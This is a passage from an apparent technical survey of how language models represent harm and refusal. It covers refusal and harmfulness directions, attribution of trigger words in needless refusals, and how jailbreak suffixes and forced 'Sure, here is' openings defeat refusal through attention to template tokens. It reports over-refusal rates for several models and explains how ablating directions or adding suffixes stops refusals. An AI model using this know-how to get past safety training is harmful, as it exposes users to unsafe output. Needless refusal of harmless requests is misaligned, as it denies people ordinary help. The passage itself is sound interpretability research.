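The activations at I7 grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, and those at T5 grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the few tokens before I7, but I7 was the only position where the activations for both mixed groups sorted by harm in every model.

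They point out that the T5 result has another possible explanation. A model might answer a harmful instruction because, by T5, it wrongly represents the instruction as harmless. The T5 activations would then still group by whether the model represents the instruction as harmful, and the pattern would look the same, so clustering cannot rule out this explanation.

The result at I7 has a weakness too, because the activations there depend heavily on which token comes last. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) derived a harm direction at this position in 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained the direction's readings. If the harmful instructions in a dataset tend to end with a word and the harmless ones with a full stop, a difference in means at I7 partly measures punctuation. Harmful instructions from the same dataset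 would then group together whether or not the model refused them. The last token probably doesn't explain all of the harm readings, though. After the study corrected for it, models trained on the same data still agreed on the harm readings about as well as on the refusal readings, with a correlation of 0.74 in most training recipes.

### The reply inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at I7. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. But adding either direction to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so ordinary steering (adding a direction to change behaviour) can't show that they do different things.

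The reply inversion test gets around this by making a judgement of harm call for an affirmative word. The researchers put a request into a sentence about what the user wants, then ask, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They then add or subtract one of the directions and see whether the answer changes. Their examples are a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb:

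| Request | Answer before | Intervention | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | No | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Cake | No | add the refusal direction | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | add the refusal direction | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction turns "No" into "Certainly", as a changed judgement would, so the direction doesn't simply promote refusal words. A direction that tracked only punctuation would be unlikely to have this effect, which makes the test better evidence than the clusters at I7.

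The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement is weaker. "No" is the correct answer in the cake example, but it is also the kind of word that the refusal direction promotes. If adding the direction had also changed the judgement, the push towards "No" could have hidden the change. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection, that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. In reply, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers. They suggested that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal, which can be an apology in one context and "No" in another. If so, the direction is close to the first-token score, since both concern how the reply opens.

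Two further results support the separation by showing that information about harm can be present in a model that doesn't refuse. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its harmfulness readings. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from these readings and tested it on jailbreaks that use persuasion. For Qwen2, they report 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

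The harm and refusal directions are more separate in some layers than in others. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, derived both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and found the same general structure in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched the layers of the closely related Llama 3 8B for the best direction to remove and chose one from layer 12. If the two models are organised alike, that direction comes from a layer where harm and refusal are hard to separate, so removing "refusal" there probably removes much of the harm signal too.

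The harmfulness direction may not be a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that it varied between categories of harm, while the refusal direction was more consistent. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace derived directions for seven categories. Violence, financial crime and some others formed a fairly tight cluster, with privacy violations further away. Such directions could also separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in a model that had barely begun training. But when they reworded the test prompts to avoid shared vocabulary, the score dropped from above 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, so a direction that separates prompts well may only be tracking their vocabulary.

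### One refusal direction or several

The 2024 result shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but there could be others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for them by training vectors with gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. Adding more of a vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

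They found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all mixtures of a few perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with weights that are zero or positive, and not all zero:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The search aimed for cones in which every direction controls refusal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Some sampled directions worked better than others, and the weakest got much worse as the number of dimensions grew in the Qwen models, especially the smaller ones.

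Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. If $r \cdot v = 0$ and $v$ has length 1, removing $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that point in the network:

$$r \cdot \left(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\right) = r \cdot x$$

But later layers compute their contributions from the altered vector. If one of them normally adds $r$ in response to $v$, removing $v$ also reduces $r$ from that layer onwards. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that removing either one reduced the other in later layers.

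They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition. Removing any one of them stopped refusals far more often than removing a random vector did, though each new direction tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which would be surprising if they were all versions of one signal.

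The design may limit how distinct these directions can be. The researchers trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction, so each one learned to reproduce that direction's effects. The finding that different vectors can produce those effects still stands, but the number of separate mechanisms is uncertain.

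In other studies, one direction matters much more than the rest. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranked directions by importance and found that removing them was much less effective when the first was left out. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction caused refusals. Adding the second caused refusals for some prompts but soon produced garbage, and adding the fifth caused none. The paper leaves open whether a mistake in its implementation explains the difference.

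*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. For harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and adding more helped little. Different methods of extracting that direction gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well.

When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, the models declined even harmless questions, and removing the direction for harmful requests did little to stop these refusals. Removing a five-dimensional subspace built from refusals in ordinary contexts also had little effect in Llama, and it made Qwen's replies incoherent. Instructed refusal may also partly explain why Llama 2's system prompt preserved so many refusals. However, when Wang and colleagues' models were told to refuse only harmful requests,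 removing one direction still worked on those requests.

Joad and colleagues compared directions for 11 types of refusal in three models. The types ranged from hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them strongly enough made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The wording of the refusals still depended on the direction. For instance, adding one derived from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it isn't human.

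Removing the directions produced larger differences. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on a mixed set of harmful prompts that the models had refused. Removing a direction derived from one type of refusal reversed between 0% and 73.5% of these refusals, and mostly less than 25%. Removing a single direction built from all 11 types reversed between 69.5% and 87.1%, depending on the model.

Geometry partly explains how a single direction can affect many kinds of refusal without being the direction that any of them uses. Suppose 11 vectors of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another. Their average then has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with each of them. Removing the direction of one vector takes away 25% of the squared length of each of the others, while removing the direction of the average takes away about 55% of the squared length of all 11.

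For harmful requests, then, the phrase "a single direction" is accurate in the sense that one well-chosen direction is enough to control refusal, but misleading if it suggests that no other direction would work or that the same one covers every kind of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations vary along more dimensions for wrongly refused harmless requests than for refused harmful ones, though this doesn't show how many of those dimensions affect the reply.

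### Can steering show which direction a model uses?

A direction can pass both the addition and removal tests without being the one the model normally uses. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever the component along $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ is above 5. The harmful prompts have components of 6.2 and 6.6, and the harmless ones have components of 1.2 and 1.6.

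Removing the direction $(1, 0)$ changes the harmful prompts to $(0, 4)$ and $(0, 6)$, whose components along $\hat{r}$ are 3.2 and 4.8, so the refusals stop. Adding it seven times changes the harmless prompts to $(9, 0)$ and $(7, 2)$, with components of 5.4 and 5.8, so refusals begin. Both interventions work because $(1, 0)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction that later layers respond to. A researcher who ran only these tests could easily mistake $(1, 0)$ for the refusal direction.

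*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. Steering finds a direction that acts as a "control handle", but showing that the model represents a concept takes more evidence, such as the direction also working on other kinds of data and affecting little else.

The size of the added vector also matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations, on simple word tasks rather than refusal. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, while vectors of the same length in other directions had effects of at most 0.085. In Qwen, three of these comparison vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, larger than the intended vector's 0.544. A refusal experiment without such comparisons can't rule out that many other large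 vectors would have had the same effect.

Different vectors may also have the same effect because they feed into the same later computations. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how refusal steering works in three model families. Vectors from different methods acted through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer, which fits Joad and colleagues' finding that very different directions have nearly the same effect on refusal rates. Freezing the attention scores during steering reduced its performance by only 8.83%, so the vectors seem to work mainly by changing the information that attention heads carry, and much less by changing where the heads attend.

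A direction with a specific effect may still act late in the model's computation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes its refusal direction as a way to control how the reply opens. Finding that direction doesn't identify the earlier circuitry that produces the refusal. Suppressing refusal changed how replies began but didn't reveal facts that the model had seemed to be withholding.

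Activation patching between natural prompts avoids some of these problems because the inserted values come from real inputs. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, did this in OLMo 3 7B with 42 matched pairs of requests, swapping only the part of the activations that lay in a "moral subspace" derived by contrasting moral with neutral text. As the swapped part was widened, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once it matched that of a single harm direction.

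This is better evidence than steering provides that a harm signal normally feeds into refusal. However, about three quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral subspace, which leaves much of the input unidentified. The result may not hold for other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal responded to broader moral content, and the Qwen result was inconclusive.

### What a suffix search should affect

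A suffix cannot change activations at the instruction tokens, so the harmfulness reading at I7 stays the same. But it can affect the template tokens, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, the refusal signal forms. If they are right, a successful suffix should weaken that signal at T1 to T5.

Studies could easily seem to disagree about this because they measure at different tokens. When a suffix is attached, the user's message ends at the last token of the suffix instead of at I7, and the harmfulness reading at the end of the message can change. A study reporting that a suffix lowers the harm signal and one reporting that it leaves the signal intact could therefore both be correct.

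The search's loss rewards an affirmative opening, so it favours suffixes that change whatever controls the first words of the reply. It does not directly favour changing the model's judgement of harm. Running the reply inversion test on prompts with suffixes could check whether that judgement stays the same. If the suffix affects only refusal, the model should still answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm. A "No" would be harder to interpret, because the suffix might have changed the judgement or merely disrupted the answer.

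Because models have several refusal directions, a negative result from measuring only one is less informative. A suffix might leave the difference-in-means direction strong and still succeed by weakening another. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that prompts can affect at least one of their independent directions.

A suffix could also work by drawing attention away from the request. The harm signal at I7 would then be intact but have less influence on the template tokens. Steering experiments hardly test this possibility because steering works mostly without changing attention.

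## Which words in a request trigger refusal, according to gradients and deletion

The refusal and harmfulness directions show where a model holds a signal, but not which words in the request produced it. Researchers look for those words with attribution methods, which estimate how much each input token contributed to an output. Most of this work on refusal concerns harmless requests that models refuse anyway, such as "How to kill a Python process?", where one alarming word seems to cause the refusal.

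### Four ways to score a word

Let $s$ be a refusal score, such as the log-odds of a refusal opening, and $e_i$ the embedding of word $i$, again treating each word as one token. The cheapest method, gradient times input, needs one backward pass for the whole prompt:

$$G_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i}$$

The dot product of a word's embedding and the gradient of the refusal score with respect to that embedding gives a linear estimate of how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. It evaluates the word already in place, whereas a suffix search uses gradients to choose replacements.

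Integrated gradients average the gradient over many inputs instead of taking it at one. The researcher picks a neutral baseline $e'$, for instance embeddings of zero or a row of mask tokens, and moves from it to the real prompt in a straight line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\left(e' + \alpha(e - e')\right)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all the words add up to the difference in $s$ between the prompt and the baseline. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a few points along the line. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the method with 5 to 20 steps to choose which tokens to build steering vectors from.

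Token deletion scores word $i$ by measuring the difference $D_i = s(x) - s(x_{-i})$ between the full prompt and the prompt without that word, so it avoids this approximation. Some studies replace the word with a mask token so that later words keep their positions.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, also rely on removing words, but in every combination. Imagine building up the prompt by adding its words in some order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word joins, over all $n!$ possible orders $\pi$:

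$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[s\left(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\right) - s\left(P_i^{\pi}\right)\right]$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of words already present when word $i$ joins. Exact values for a ten-word request need the scores of all 1,024 subsets of its words, so researchers usually estimate them with a method called SHAP.

### When either of two words is enough

These methods can disagree completely even in a simple case. Suppose a request contains two alarming words, and let $a$ and $b$ measure their presence from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Refusal is $R = \min(1, a + b)$, so either word alone is enough for full refusal. With both present, $a = b = 1$ and $R = 1$.

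The sum $a + b$ is then 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either word leaves $R$ at 1 and the gradient for each word is 0. Deleting one word lowers the sum to 1, which still gives $R = 1$, so each deletion score is also 0. Deleting both words lowers $R$ to 0. Someone using only gradients or single deletions would conclude that neither word matters, although together they account for the whole refusal.

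Integrated gradients start from a baseline in which both words are absent and follow the line $a = b = \alpha$. The derivative of $R$ with respect to each word is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$, where the sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that, so each word scores 0.5. Shapley values also give each word 0.5, because they average over the two orders in which the words can be added. In each order, the first word raises $R$ from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing.

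The gradient fails here because the score is saturated, so small changes don't affect it. Deletion can still work when a score is saturated. If a single word produced refusal by the rule $R = \min(1, 2a)$, its gradient at $a = 1$ would be 0, but deleting it would lower $R$ from 1 to 0. Single deletions fail here because the words are redundant, so the remaining word still produces refusal.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid both failures, but they lose some information. The table also includes a rule under which refusal needs both words and one under which each word adds half.

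| Score for each word at $a = b = 1$ | Either is enough: $\min(1, a+b)$ | Both are needed: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | Each adds half: $(a+b)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deleting that word | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 isn't enough to tell which rule applies, but a researcher can find out by deleting each word alone and then both together. The joint deletion changes $R$ by 1 in every column, while the effects of the single deletions differ between columns. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of words grows, but a researcher can still test the few that look suspicious.

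Nguyen and colleagues chose integrated gradients partly because saturation shrinks the gradients of a confident model. Some of this shrinkage comes from scoring refusal as a probability. If $p$ is the probability of refusal, its gradient equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, so at $p = 0.99$ it is about a hundredth as large. That factor is the same for every word in the prompt, so it doesn't change how a plain gradient ranks the words. Saturation inside the network, as in the two-word example, can distort the ranking, and switching to log-odds doesn't fix that.

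### Trigger words in needless refusals

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built a set of 580 requests to test attribution methods on refusal. Of these, 340 are safe but alarmingly worded. Each request is labeled with the words that might cause a refusal. Of four models, DeepSeek-R1 refused the fewest safe requests (3.9%, including partial refusals). Qwen2-VL refused the most, at 27.4% according to the paper's breakdown but 57.2% according to its text.

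An alarming word alone wasn't enough to trigger refusal. All four models answered all 25 requests for definitions, including one about the chemical composition of the nerve agent sarin. But Qwen2-VL fully refused 48% of questions about the private data of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number, and DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 64%. No single word in such questions is alarming, so the refusal probably depends on a combination of words, as in the table column where both words are needed.

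Yuan and colleagues then checked how often attribution methods picked out the labelled words in Llama 3.1 8B. SHAP reached an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76, and deletion or masking of single words 0.71. These figures measure agreement with human expectations, not with the model's behaviour, and they don't show how much the methods agree with each other. A method could score well by highlighting words that sound dangerous, whether or not the model reacts to them. Deletion may have come last because it missed redundant words, or because it correctly found that some labelled words made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 91.6% of the safe requests, which leaves only about 29 needless refusals to explain.

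The study tried three ways to restore answers using the words SHAP identified. It told the model to ignore those words, had a language model rephrase the request to avoid them, or reduced attention to them while also suppressing some output scores. The table shows compliance rates for two of the four models tested.

| Intervention | Llama 2 13B, safe | Llama 2 13B, unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, safe | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe |
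|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 28.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Instruction to ignore the words | 92.1 | 30.5 | 93.0 | 71.0 |
| Rephrasing | 97.5 | 32.0 | 98.7 | 70.0 |
| Reduced attention and output suppression | 96.4 | 44.0 | 96.0 | 71.5 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, rephrasing reduced the number of needless refusals by about 85%, and the instruction to ignore the words reduced it by about 17%. The instruction is a poor test of a word's influence, though, because it repeats the word in the prompt. Rephrasing can change much more than the trigger, so it shows that wording matters when the intent stays roughly the same, but not that the highlighted words were responsible. Showing that would have required deleting the words, or rephrasing around randomly chosen words for comparison.

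Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger search for trigger words, covering 25 models, in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*. For each model, they trained a small classifier to predict which prompts the model would refuse. They applied integrated gradients to the classifier and gave the three highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which wrote new harmless prompts around them. This produced a collection of 450,000 prompts. Tokens related to theft or insults ranked high in several model families. Qwen and Gemma models shared triggers such as "sneak" and the word fragment "ians", while Llama models had more varied triggers.

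These words trigger the classifiers, but a classifier can predict a model's refusals well while relying on different words than the model does. All 25 classifiers started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same two datasets, which may account for some of the overlap between families. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists of machine-generated text for detecting hate speech, which may explain the trigger "ians", a common ending in the names of nationalities and religious groups.

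The ranking also favours rare words by design. Pu and colleagues divided each word's attribution by the word's frequency in English, so a word a thousand times rarer than another needs only a thousandth of the attribution to rank equally. This removes uninformative words like "the", but it would also hide any influence of common phrases such as "how do I". The study did measure refusal rates on the real models, which supports using the prompts to test for needless refusal. It didn't delete the trigger words to see whether the models would then answer.

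Single words may also be too small a unit of analysis. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) divides each request into a background sentence, which may or may not sound risky, and a question, which determines whether an answer could do harm. Wu and colleagues summed gradient times input over each sentence for the first six tokens of the reply. Among several versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, attribution was clearly more positive for the question than for the background only in a version fine-tuned to reason about consequences. They consider this one reason the training works.

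The models' behaviour gives this explanation limited support. Although its attribution had moved to the question, the version trained on consequences still refused 53.2% of harmless requests with risky-sounding backgrounds, compared with 26.0% for the original model and 55.0% for a version trained on ordinary safety reasoning. Attribution sums are also hard to compare between models, because positive attribution supports whatever the model is writing, which may be a refusal in one case and an answer in another. Wu and colleagues describe their attribution analysis as "limited to surface-level correlations".

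### Masking words in reasoning models

In a reasoning model, a word can affect the final refusal directly or through the reasoning that precedes it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, measured only the direct effect. For each harmful request they took a refusal that the model had written, replaced one token of the request with a neutral mask, and recalculated the probability of the same refusal:

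$$\mathrm{TSS}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left[\log p\left(y_t \mid \tilde{x}^{(i)}, c, y_{<t}\right) - \log p\left(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}\right)\right]\right|$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is the request with token $i$ masked, $c$ is the original reasoning, and $A$ covers the tokens $y_t$ of the final refusal. Liu and colleagues averaged the score over three prompt formats. The reasoning stays fixed, so if it already contains the decision to refuse, a word that led the model to that decision can score low. The absolute value also hides whether masking made the refusal more or less likely.

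One example is a role-play prompt that asks for insider trading information. The paper's list of high-scoring tokens includes "unpublished", "knowledge", "reveal", "prices", "sought", "Begin" and fragments of "privy" and "windfalls", but not "insider". The prompt describes the same request in several other ways, so masking "insider" alone may have changed little, as with the redundant words in the worked example. Without a template, the highest-scoring word was "Imagine", the first word of the prompt. It didn't stand out in the other formats, which suggests that its high score came from its position rather than its meaning.

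Liu and colleagues used high-scoring words to write harmless requests and trained models to answer them. If the scores identify the words that cause needless refusals, this training should reduce such refusals more than training on requests built around other words. The table compares ways of choosing the words for a 7-billion-parameter model. Needless refusals are averaged over three test sets of 100 harmless requests each, and the last column gives the share of harmful requests on which the model avoided an unsafe reply.

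| How the training words were chosen | Needless refusals (%) | Harmful requests handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added requests | 48.67 | 90.20 |
| At random | 35.33 | 80.22 |
| Gradient times input | 34.33 | 80.13 |
| Attention | 32.67 | 85.31 |
| Masking one token | 28.00 | 85.86 |

Choosing words at random gave about two thirds of the improvement that masking did, so most of the benefit came from training on more harmless requests rather than from identifying particular triggers. Gradient times input was only one point better than random choice on needless refusals. That difference is probably noise, because the rate varied by about as much when Liu and colleagues retrained a smaller model with three random seeds. Masking's lead of more than six points over gradients seems more substantial, though it comes from one training run per method. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline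 gave nearly the same result as gradient times input.

Masking two or three neighbouring tokens led to a needless refusal rate of about 33%, worse than masking one. A longer mask disturbs the prompt more, though in principle it should also catch some redundancy between neighbours. This experiment measures the effect of later training, not the accuracy of the scores.

Another test looks like strong evidence that words alone trigger refusal. Liu and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts to 150 harmful requests, keeping the high-scoring words. A model trained for safety by reinforcement learning handled 98.67% of the harmful requests safely, but it also failed to answer 94.67% of the harmless ones properly. After the new training, it failed on 32.67% of the harmless requests and handled almost the same share of harmful ones safely.

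However, the original model already refused 70% of harmless requests on one standard test of needless refusal and 94% on another, and neither test used the selected words. The instructions for writing the harmless partners also asked for text that would look sensitive to a keyword filter, so the partners could contain other alarming words. The test with these partners shows that the model judged intent badly, but attributing its refusals to the high-scoring words would require a comparison with equally sensitive requests without those words.

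### Gradient scores compared with actual edits

The most direct comparison of gradients with edits uses conversations in which a model gave an unsafe answer, so it concerns compliance rather than refusal. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, replaced a turn or phrase in the user's messages with neutral text, kept the user's other turns and generated new replies. They counted the turn or phrase as evidence if a judge's rating of how unsafe the replies were fell by at least 0.25.

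They then tested whether they could find the same evidence using gradients of the log-probability of the first unsafe reply, in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion. In the table, average precision measures ranking quality, with a maximum of 100. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a character inside the evidence ranks above one outside it.

| Method | Turns: average precision | Turns: top-ranked turn is evidence | Phrases: average precision | Phrases: AUROC |
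|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 83.1 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.0 | 49.5 | 82.5 | 53.3 |
| Random ranking | not reported | not reported | about 82.4 | 50 |

Both methods were close to chance at finding the right phrases. Their average precision looks high only because 82.4% of the labeled characters belonged to the evidence. They seem more useful for finding the right turn, but it is hard to tell how much more without a chance level for that task.

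Integrated gradients also did worse than gradient times input on turns, even though they handle saturation better in theory, perhaps because the path from the zero baseline runs through inputs that resemble no real text. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the mismatch between gradients and edits to effects that saturate or spread across a phrase. The gradient is also computed for one fixed reply, while an edit can change how the whole conversation develops.

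This result seems to contradict the study by Yuan and colleagues, where integrated gradients did better than deletion, but the two studies used different standards. Yuan and colleagues judged the methods against words that people had labelled, whereas Subramanian and colleagues judged them against the effects of edits, which naturally favours methods based on edits. The effects of edits are the more relevant standard for determining what a model responds to.

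Edits also need controls. Subramanian and colleagues trained a separate model to locate evidence and tested it by deleting 15% of the user's words and regenerating the replies. They used 99 conversations that ended in an unsafe reply when replayed unedited. Deleting the words their model selected made the final reply safe in 84.3% of cases. Deleting the same number of random words did so in 49.5%, so more than half of the apparent effect could have come from damaging the prompt, regardless of which words were deleted.

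Deleting words that appear on a list of alarming vocabulary made only 33.5% of these replies safe, fewer than random deletion did. Alarming words evidently did not lead the models to comply. They might still push a model towards refusing, even in a conversation where it eventually complies, in which case deleting them would remove a reason to refuse.

### From attribution to cause

An attribution score depends on the baseline the researcher compares the prompt with, so it can change even when the model and the prompt stay the same. In the two-word example, suppose the baseline already contains the first alarming word, so that $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. $R$ is then 1 at the baseline, at the real prompt and everywhere between them, so integrated gradients give both words 0 instead of 0.5.

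Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their attributions can vary with the baseline. Zero embeddings are convenient but don't correspond to an actual request, so a matched request makes the comparison easier to interpret. If the baseline is "How to stop a Python process?", a researcher can use the scores to explain why the model treats "kill" differently from "stop".

A word's ranking depends just as much on which output is scored. Liu and colleagues' masking score averages log-probability over every token of a particular refusal, and refusals often repeat words from the request. Suppose a 20-token refusal mentions "trading", and masking that word in the request lowers the log-probability of its repetition by 6 but changes nothing else. The average falls by 0.3, which could put "trading" high in the ranking even though the model is just as likely to refuse.

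Nguyen and colleagues reduce this problem by attributing a difference between two replies:

$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x)$$

For refusal, $y_{\text{pos}}$ could be a refusal and $y_{\text{neg}}$ an answer to the same request. If a word makes both replies more likely because both mention the topic, its effects mostly cancel out. A deletion test of such scores used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a common falsehood. Removing the tokens that favoured the worse answer shifted the models towards the better one, and removing those that favoured the better answer had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the method works on those questions, but the test didn't involve refusal.

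Deleting words can distort the refusal score by making the prompt unnatural. If "kill" is deleted, leaving "How to a Python process?", a model might respond with a request for clarification. A check for refusal phrases would count that reply as a non-refusal and attribute the original refusal to "kill", though the reply may have changed only because the question no longer made sense. Shapley values depend even more on such fragments, since most subsets of a sentence's words are ungrammatical. Replacing "kill" with "stop" keeps the prompt natural, but the result then measures the difference between the two words rather than the effect of "kill" alone.

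If replacing a word with a natural substitute restores the answer, while similar substitutions elsewhere in the request don't, the original word was probably necessary for that refusal. Testing whether the word is enough to cause refusal requires adding it to requests that the model would otherwise answer. The definition requests in the set by Yuan and colleagues suggest that many alarming words would not be enough, at least in that context.

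Even a well-controlled substitution doesn't show what the word changes inside the model. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately, so a trigger word may cause refusal without making the model represent the request as harmful. A researcher could test this by replacing "kill" with "stop" and measuring activation along the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and along the refusal direction at the last template token. If only the refusal signal fell, the word would trigger refusal but not the judgement of harm.

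## How a suffix acts through attention to the template tokens

A suffix cannot change the activations at the instruction tokens, so it has to act through attention from later positions. The template tokens can attend to the suffix before the model writes anything, and each token of the reply can attend to it as the model writes. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much a jailbreak depends on the path through the template tokens. They paired each of 1,200 GCG suffixes with each of 741 harmful requests and ran the resulting 889,200 prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google. This pairing also let them measure each suffix's universality and compare strong suffixes with weak ones.

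### Blocking attention to the suffix

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions. Researchers usually set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the model converts them into weights. The blocked weights become zero, and the others grow until they add up to 1 again. Suppose a template token gives a weight of 0.5 to the request, 0.4 to the suffix and 0.1 to everything else. Blocking the suffix raises the other two weights to about 0.83 and 0.17. The suffix stays in the prompt, and the reply tokens can still attend to it.

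When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix, nearly all the previously successful attacks failed. They call the mechanism "shallow" because it operates at the few positions just before the reply.

Causal attention makes much of this result unavoidable. If the block covers every layer, the template tokens can draw only on the system text, the request and one another, so their activations are almost the same as for the bare request. Small differences remain because the suffix still puts more distance between the request and the template tokens, and models encode distance. The model should therefore open its reply as it would for the bare request, usually with a refusal. This means that even a suffix that acted mainly later, by influencing the reply directly, would fail under this block.

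Forcing the reply to begin with "Sure, here is" makes the test more informative, because everything the model writes next can draw on the suffix directly. Most attacks still failed when Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix, so direct attention from the reply to the suffix was evidently not enough for these attacks. The template tokens can still matter after the opening because every token of the reply can attend to them and use the information they carry from the suffix.

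This version of the test only works in a model that often refuses even after an affirmative opening, and some models rarely do. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, forced the same opening on several small models without adding a suffix. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 98% to 24% in the 7B version. In the 1.5B model, most attacks would probably survive the block because the forced opening succeeds by itself. How much the template tokens matter after the first few words therefore probably differs between models.

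### Could the block simply be damaging the model?

A knockout removes information, but it also disturbs the model's computation, and that disturbance alone may cause a refusal. Kwon tested for this with forced openings in Qwen 2.5 1.5B by comparing the knockout with removing an equal amount of attention elsewhere. Blocking attention from the early part of the response to the forced words raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 12 to 30. Removing the same amount of attention elsewhere did not restore refusal in this way, so the effect was specific to the opening.

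Kwon then ran the test on a base model, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress. Blocking attention to the opening cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the comparison block left it at 64%. Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly through ordinary text continuation, in which a model that has begun a list of instructions keeps writing it.

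A suffix could work partly in the same way. The search selects it for making an affirmative opening likely, and it may do so without weakening anything specific to refusal. Knockout can identify the path a suffix uses, but it can't distinguish promoting an affirmative opening from weakening refusal, because blocking the path stops both.

Activation patching can copy the activations at the template tokens from a prompt that succeeds into a matched prompt that fails, to test whether the information reaching those tokens is enough for a jailbreak. If both prompts contain the same request, any difference in these activations must come from the suffixes, because the template tokens are identical. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran a patching test on 300 matched pairs, and the results supported the same path through the template tokens.

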